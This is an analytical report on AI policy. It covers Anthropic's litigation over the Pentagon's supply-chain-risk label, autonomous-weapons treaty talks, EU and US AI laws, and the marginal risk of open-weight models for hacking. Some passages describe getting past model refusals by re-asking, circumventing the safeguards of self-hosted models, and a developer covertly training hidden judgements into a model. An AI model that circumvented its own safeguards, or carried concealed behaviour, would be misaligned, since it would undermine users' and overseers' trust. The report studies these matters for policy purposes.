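In California, Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that Anthropic did not become an adversary by openly refusing a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, such as using the Pentagon's ordinary procurement powers to remove Claude, although the law requires it.

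For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Hegseth had publicly condemned the company's "arrogance", and Michael's memo justifying the designation complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not accept this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had questioned its trustworthiness until the dispute became public.

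Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, and MeriTalk noted that she left the Pentagon free to choose another AI vendor by lawful means.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the questions about the overseas operation had added to the Pentagon's doubts about whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but thought them irrelevant, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported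 that the majority considered balancing the risks a matter for the President and the Secretary of War.

The majority also held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic answered them, and Hegseth refused to change his mind on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice.

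The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings conflict over why the government acted, although Hegseth made both designations in the same week. The motives are hard to separate because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same statement. His refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin's account is more convincing on that point.

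Hegseth's wider boycott therefore has no legal basis, but the exclusion under the 2018 law remains. That law lets the Pentagon refuse contracts with Anthropic and stop contractors from using Claude in work for the department.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In California the government backed away from this claim. According to the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test any new version before use.

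The remaining worry was that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and political judgements into a future version. Lin answered that many vendors could hide something in an update, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. Katsas thought the risk from new versions was enough, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Testers would probably find a restriction that the developer had trained into the model if it caused refusals in ordinary military work, but they could easily miss one that caused refusals only in rare circumstances. This is a good reason to be careful with any language model in a weapons system, so it hardly justifies singling out Anthropic, especially since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

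The government's lawyers repeatedly cited an ordinary refusal from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency was dissatisfied or suspected bad intent.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic, since leading developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests as a safeguard. One restriction Katsas described, which hardly anyone opposes, stops Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulating it, a Secretary could use the 2018 law against almost any AI supplier that rejected his terms. Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between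 accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label.

Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the court to reconsider. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

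The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it accepted use for all lawful purposes but described limits of its own, including no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording was narrower, barring the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic's exception would have applied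 whether or not any rule required human control.

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not later loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. But this protection is only as strong as those rules, which leave commanders considerable discretion. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the messaging about the deal "straight up lies". The memo is weak evidence about the contract because he was writing about a rival on the day he lost the Pentagon as a customer.

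OpenAI may have been better able to enforce its limits. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff. A drone that loses its connection cannot use a model in a distant data centre, so cloud-only access makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for weapons that stay connected. Anthropic's contract had a stricter rule, but the company could not observe whether the Pentagon followed it.

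Google gave up its limit without a dispute. In 2018, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In *Responsible AI* (2025), the Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security.

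Google's old pledge was much broader than Anthropic's exceptions, which allowed most military uses and protected only Americans from surveillance. It was also easier to abandon, because Google had made it to the public and could withdraw it alone. Anthropic had put its limits into a contract, so the Pentagon had to bargain for their removal or find another supplier. Some employees at Google and OpenAI seem to have preferred Anthropic's approach, since a group of them filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit.

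### Maven and the school in Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the break. During the war, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The President's order allowed this because it gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude.

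One American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

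Nobody has shown publicly that Claude helped select the school. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. His answer is plausible because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests, but for the same reason the company could not have checked whether the Pentagon was respecting the two exceptions.

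Even if Claude ranked the school as a target, that use would probably have been permitted. Anthropic's exception covered weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. It did not cover a model that searches intelligence, proposes targets and ranks them, as long as a person approves each strike. Amodei's statement listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

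Human approval protects civilians only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the system. Suppose a system examines 1,000 buildings, of which 10 are military, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It will label about 10 military buildings and about 10 civilian ones as military, so about half of its list will be wrong. The officer who reviews the list is the only remaining safeguard, and may catch very few of the errors if he or she sees the same outdated satellite image as the system.

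The speed of a thousand targets in 24 hours doesn't by itself prove that people approved strikes carelessly. A single officer working around the clock would have only about 86 seconds for each target, but twenty officers would have nearly half an hour, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. To judge how careful the review was, investigators would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what they saw and how often they rejected the system's suggestions.

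The reliability argument also applies, though less strongly, to models that rank targets for human review. A mistake in a ranking can kill people if the reviewer misses it, whereas a fully autonomous weapon has no reviewer. Anthropic prohibited the use in which an unreliable model is most dangerous. But the Pentagon said it didn't want to use models that way, and models were already helping to choose targets in ways Anthropic permitted.

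A contract could set a stricter standard, such as a minimum time for review, a second source of intelligence or a record of every rejected target. These terms would address the failures that officials reportedly described after Minab, but they would also require someone to check how the military conducts its strikes. If Anthropic did this, it would take on the kind of role in operations that Amodei said the company did not want, and the Pentagon's complaint about a corporate veto would be much harder to answer.

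## What laws and treaty talks cover

No treaty or US policy prohibits fully autonomous weapons outright, so Anthropic had to defend its contractual ban on them. Governments have written rules related to autonomous weapons, social bots and malware, but most apply to the people who use weapons or bots. The few that apply to language models themselves cover hacking and, in Europe, manipulation. None of these lists conventional weapons as a separate danger.

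| Rule | Harm | Whom it binds | Model or use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | The US military | Use | Policy since 2012, revised in 2023 |
| UN "elements" on autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Use | Under discussion until 2028 |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duties | Social bots | Companies that build or use AI systems | Use | In force since August 2026 |
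| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Hacking and manipulation | Developers | Model | In force since August 2025, with a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | Cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself | Developers of the largest models | Model, mainly through disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Model, mainly through disclosure | Due to apply from January 2027 |
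| California's bot law | Bots that sell things or sway votes | Anyone who uses one | Use | In force since July 2019 |

### The Pentagon's own rule

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 allows the military to build autonomous weapons. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department must test them under realistic conditions. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

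A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon, without approving each target, so the directive permits some weapons that Anthropic's contract prohibited. The directive is also only department policy, so a later secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. OpenAI tried to guard against that risk in its own contract.

### The draft text in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft the "elements" of an agreement, leaving open whether the agreement would be binding. The group adopted the elements by consensus in early September 2026.

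An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It prohibits using such a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law (the law of war) requires. Under the text, states should keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control", for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

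The 2025 draft does not mention language models or artificial intelligence. It refers to machine learning only in a clause meant to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's involvement. This omission makes little difference to which weapons the draft covers, because the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its software. The definition would cover the Russian freelancers' swarm, which has a small language model on board to choose whether to attack, but not a system like Maven, as long as a person approves each strike.

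In September the chair made the emphasis on capability explicit. According to an automatic, unofficial UN transcript, he recorded that a weapon's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant to the definition, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by calling a drone a surveillance tool if the drone can select and attack targets. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that military staff have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon that searches an area for any tank to attack is still autonomous, even though a person told it to look for tanks.

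The experts reached consensus by cutting parts of the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version does not refer to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier versions referred to international law as a whole.

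Two of these cuts matter most for language models. The first is design and development, the stage at which a coding model contributes to a weapon, as Claude did in Yemen. The second is the word "reliability", which the diplomats removed in the same year that Amodei gave reliability as his main reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. France later listed limits on a weapon's power to change its mission parameters, the subject of the draft's only clause on machine learning, among the points still missing.

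### What the governments want

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. At a preparatory meeting in September, it argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, records Russia's view that such weapons have large advantages under humanitarian law.

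At the same meeting, the United States praised the agreed definition and asked for several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with small groups for legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to tell one another voluntarily how they carry out their obligations. Its basic position dates back to at least 2015, when the US delegation observed in *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that no specific provision of humanitarian law prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons, which supporters of a treaty regard as the problem.

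Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. Austria warned that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining disagreements. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat the past ten years' discussions. Supporters differ on the details. Switzerland, for instance, would accept a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

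The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most specific demands. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for negotiations on a binding agreement in 2027 and for two rules that the draft lacks:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
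- A restriction of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon strikes it.

The ICRC's ban would be much easier to apply than a general requirement of human judgement. Investigators could check whether a weapon's target categories include people. The Russian swarm's did, so it would violate the ban. But drones attack individual soldiers every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and neither country is likely to give up the option of automating those attacks while the other keeps it.

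### The decision of 21 November

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, making up 55% of its members. During the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a single opposing state can block an agreement.

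The conference ended on 21 November after a week of talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The convention's members had first taken up the subject 13 years earlier. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed the lack of a treaty mandate on US and Russian opposition. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), Reuters emphasised Russia, whose objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Israel also opposed binding rules.

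The Swiss chair of the conference called the result a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems fair. The talks now have a deadline, and countries have agreed on a definition after a decade of trying.

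Even a binding version of the September text might change little. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that every "must" in it only restates duties a state already has. The ICRC proposed its two additions partly so that the text would do more than repeat humanitarian law.

Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider leaving the convention and writing a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. South Africa wants binding rules but opposes such a move because it would split the discussion. A treaty without the main producers could still discourage other countries from buying these weapons, but it wouldn't restrain the armies most likely to use them in the next few years.

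### European rules on bots and models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. A public model such as Claude remains under the Act even when a customer uses it to design a missile, because the model has many other uses. But the Act contains no rule about that customer's project.

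Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the part most relevant to social bots. A company that builds an AI system to talk to people must make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

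The French advertising agency LKM is a good test of these duties because it was based in the EU and published thousands of articles on politics. If it published them today without labels, it would probably be breaking the law, because invented journalists can't take editorial responsibility. It might try to avoid the labelling requirement by having an employee skim each article and naming the company as publisher. Operators who hide their identity are the least likely to label their output, so the duty works best against businesses that can be located and have something to lose.

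The Act also bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban might cover a persona that persuades someone to hand over their savings. It would be hard to apply to political persuasion, because a court would have to decide that changing someone's vote had harmed them.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also test their models, reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duties apply either way. A developer that breaches them risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

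The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for people who could not otherwise carry them out. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A signatory may put a model on the market only if it judges these risks acceptable. The Code therefore makes persuasion a reason to withhold a model, only months after OpenAI removed it from its own list of such reasons. The developer still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, and OpenAI's "exploratory" treatment of manipulation shows that this may require little in practice.

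The Digital Omnibus, the amendments that EU lawmakers took up in 2026, mainly concerned deadlines. The Commission's proposal gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on sale. It did not change the military exclusion or the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

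### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 mostly turns a company's voluntary release rules into public promises that the attorney general can enforce, and it doesn't prohibit the release of any model.

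Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
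3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out most of the cases that people cite when they call for limits. It doesn't cover persuasion, or expert help with a conventional missile, however many people the missile might kill. Ransomware written by a model at someone's request doesn't meet the "no meaningful human oversight" condition, because a person is directing the model. The same is arguably true of the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which people approved the important steps. The break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody ordered, fits the description of the conduct much better, but it would count only if it also met the threshold for deaths, injuries or damage.

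SB 53 also excludes information that the public can get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. In effect, this makes marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing sources, part of the law. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not cover the Pentagon's lawful use of Claude.

New York's legislature went further than California when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

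California's older bot law, by contrast, applies to the people who use bots, not to developers. Since July 2019, it has been illegal to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot don't break the law. The operators of the fox8 network, which mostly promoted cryptocurrency, might have broken it if they aimed to sell to Californians. The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit probably didn't violate it, because they weren't used to sell anything or influence a vote. The law also covers only accounts whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so it doesn't apply to someone who pastes text from ChatGPT into a fake profile by hand.

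The executive branch has done more than Congress to shape these rules. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it gives developers reason to hope that a court will strike them down. In June 2026, officials imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These limited the models directly and far more drastically than the state laws do, but officials had no published standard for when a model is too dangerous.

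### Whether existing law is enough

Many opponents of new rules argue that the harmful acts are already illegal, and for hacking they are right. Breaking into a network, extorting its owner and selling stolen data are crimes in the United States and the EU whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so new laws against AI-written malware would add little.

The main weakness of criminal law is enforcement, because prosecutors have to identify and arrest a suspect, and spies who work for Russia or China are usually out of reach. The law also applies mostly after the damage is done. By Anderljung and Hazell's reasoning, the case for limiting models is much stronger as a defense against attackers whom no court can punish than against a fraudster who lives in the same country as the victims.

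Existing law covers fake accounts much less well. Using one to cheat people out of money is fraud, but using one merely to express opinions usually breaks only the platform's rules. The US Constitution protects anonymous speech and a good deal of false speech about politics. Part of this gap is deliberate, since a law broad enough to cover every fake commentator would also cover dissidents who write under false names. Rules that require automated accounts to identify themselves as automated avoid much of that problem, but they depend on somebody detecting the automation.

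In war, attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks are illegal whatever the weapon. The UN General Assembly has reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon, autonomous or not, if it can't be used in line with humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that many states must also review new weapons before adopting them. This duty comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, though the United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy. States conduct their own reviews and seldom publish them.

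Humanitarian law doesn't always tell commanders what they must do, even though Russia and the United States can reasonably say that it applies to autonomous weapons. It requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, but it sets no acceptable error rate for a machine and no minimum time for an officer to check the machine's suggestions. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians by mistake, the state may owe reparations, but it may be impossible to convict anyone, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness.

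The weapons projects in Yemen and Russia expose a different gap, because no rule in the table would clearly have required the developer, Anthropic, to look for the groups behind them. The EU's duties concern other risks, the only weapons California's law covers are weapons of mass destruction, and the Geneva text no longer refers to design and development. US law prohibits knowingly helping a designated terrorist group, but a developer doesn't know whom it is helping when customers hide who they are. Anthropic banned both groups under its own usage policy.

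## Models anyone can download

Anthropic could ban the weapons developers in Yemen and Russia because they used Claude through its servers. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computers, without an account that the model's maker could close. If limits on Claude or ChatGPT merely send attackers to such a model, they cause mistaken refusals for honest users without preventing attacks.

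A surveillance platform in Mali is a partial example. Anthropic found that a subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a system called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and a language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the dossier component doesn't require one. Anthropic banned the subscriber, which ended the engineering help, but the ban did not affect the platform, which ran on local computers with a local language model.

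The consultant in this surveillance case used a leading commercial model for design and programming, and a local one for the repetitive work of writing dossiers. People could divide work on weapons, bots or malware the same way. Refusing to help with the design and programming might have slowed the project, but the ban came after that stage and changed little. The objection is therefore right about finished tools and routine tasks. For work that only the best models do well, whether it holds depends on how soon a downloadable model can do the same.

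### What a developer can still do

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can adapt them more freely, and they can run on the user's own hardware. The developer usually can't see what people do with them and can't take them back. These last two differences make most of the usual limits ineffective, including bans and classifiers. The developer can still put a usage policy in the licence, but has little means of enforcing it.

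Downloaded models retain the refusals they were trained to give, but these are weak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a few refusals when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, and got past them by asking again, according to its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards.

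Companies that run open models for paying customers still have some control over how the models are used. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with these companies to monitor use, though this wouldn't cover people who run the models on their own machines.

A developer's best chance to prevent misuse of a downloadable model is before publishing it. The developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge from a trained model (unlearning). *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) counts unlearning among the safeguards that are harder to undo. Both methods are less promising for hacking than for a more self-contained subject such as virology.

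A developer can also let outsiders test a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Eleven days is long enough for a quick test but leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find.

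The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would vary scrutiny by model, with the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release for those that exceed the best closed models. That seems too lenient toward models just below the frontier. An open model that only equals last spring's Mythos still adds risk, because Anthropic never offered Mythos to the public without safeguards.

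### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to replace general alarm about open models with a fixed set of questions. They took seven misuses that people had linked to open models, including cyberattacks, disinformation and spear phishing, chose one earlier study of each, and checked how fully it covered six steps. For malware they used *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), and for disinformation they used a 2023 study by Musser on the cost of producing propaganda.

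| Step | Malware, in Seger and colleagues | Disinformation, in Musser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat, the attackers and their resources | Partial | Clear |
| 2. Describe the harm that occurs without open models | Missing | Partial |
| 3. Describe the defences that already exist | Partial | Missing |
| 4. Show what open models add to the harm | Missing | Missing |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could cope | Partial | Partial |
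| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Missing | Clear |

Neither study completed the fourth step, which is the important one. Seger and colleagues gave no evidence that open models had contributed to real malware incidents, and did not compare these models with web searches or jailbroken closed models. Musser showed that a model makes propaganda cheaper to write, but an operator also has to maintain accounts and evade moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought probably cost more than the writing.

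Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues said these studies could still be right, but could not by themselves show that open models had made society less safe. The framework doesn't always favour openness. Using it, they found considerable extra risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made them much easier to produce and the images had already hurt many victims.

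Kapoor and colleagues also analysed one kind of hacking themselves, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools first or pay outsiders to report flaws. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 spotted the same error in a piece of code. They knew of no case of criminals successfully using an open model this way, and judged the marginal risk low. They assumed that defenders would still have better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

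The answer also depends on what an open model is compared with. If closed models are easy to jailbreak, an open model of equal ability adds little risk. As Anthropic and OpenAI improve their safeguards, the same open model adds more. If each new open model is compared only with the last one, every release can look like a small step, even if ten of them together greatly increase what attackers can do. The framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so even a complete answer would not settle whether to publish.

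### What has filled the gap since

The evidence has grown most for hacking. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish. Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

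One success in ten is more worrying when attempts are cheap. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. But a real company might notice the first failed attempt.

GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai, has done more. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 experiment on the Firefox browser. When programmers publish a security fix, anyone can study it before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. This is good evidence of ability at the fourth step, but no public evidence shows how much damage attackers have done with open models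 that they could not have done otherwise.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) defends the sceptical view. In early autumn, Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos, that little had changed in the month after its release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called Black October. Lambert largely stands by his argument but doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. He also notes that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

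One weakness in his comparison is that by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, Project Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos for months to find and repair flaws. In April, an attacker with a downloaded copy would have faced software that nobody had yet checked that way. A calm September is therefore weak evidence that a leak in April would have been harmless. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, since a surge in reported flaws may mean that defenders are finding more of them.

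For malware alone, neither Unit 42's collection of files nor Anthropic's sample of banned accounts measured what open models had added. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what people could already use.

On disinformation, the later cases support Kapoor and colleagues' doubts, since the French and Malaysian networks had plenty of content but few readers. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which reported most of these cases, can't see campaigns that use downloaded models, which social media companies are better placed to find.

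Conventional weapons were not among the seven misuses. Anthropic's tests, including the simulated strikes in which Kimi K3 scored a few hits, show some of what open models can do, but not how much they add to what people could already do without them. The Russian swarm and the Chinese air-defence program suggest that weapons builders want models they can run without a developer's servers.

### How many months behind

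Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to ten. The newest is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the general gap had averaged four months since January.

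Open models seem to trail closed ones by more on private tests, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on 17 benchmarks, estimated the gap at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions. Estimates that rely on public tests may therefore understate the gap.

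For hacking, AISI found in July that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. But AISI had warned that its own figure did not predict whether open models would match the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

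All these figures compare models that outsiders could use or test. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka points out. Ordinary people also can't run the largest downloadable models, which need expensive servers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models running on consumer hardware match the performance of a leading model within a year. That is faster than the couple of years Helen Toner allowed for a capability to reach a gaming chip.

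### What the delay is worth

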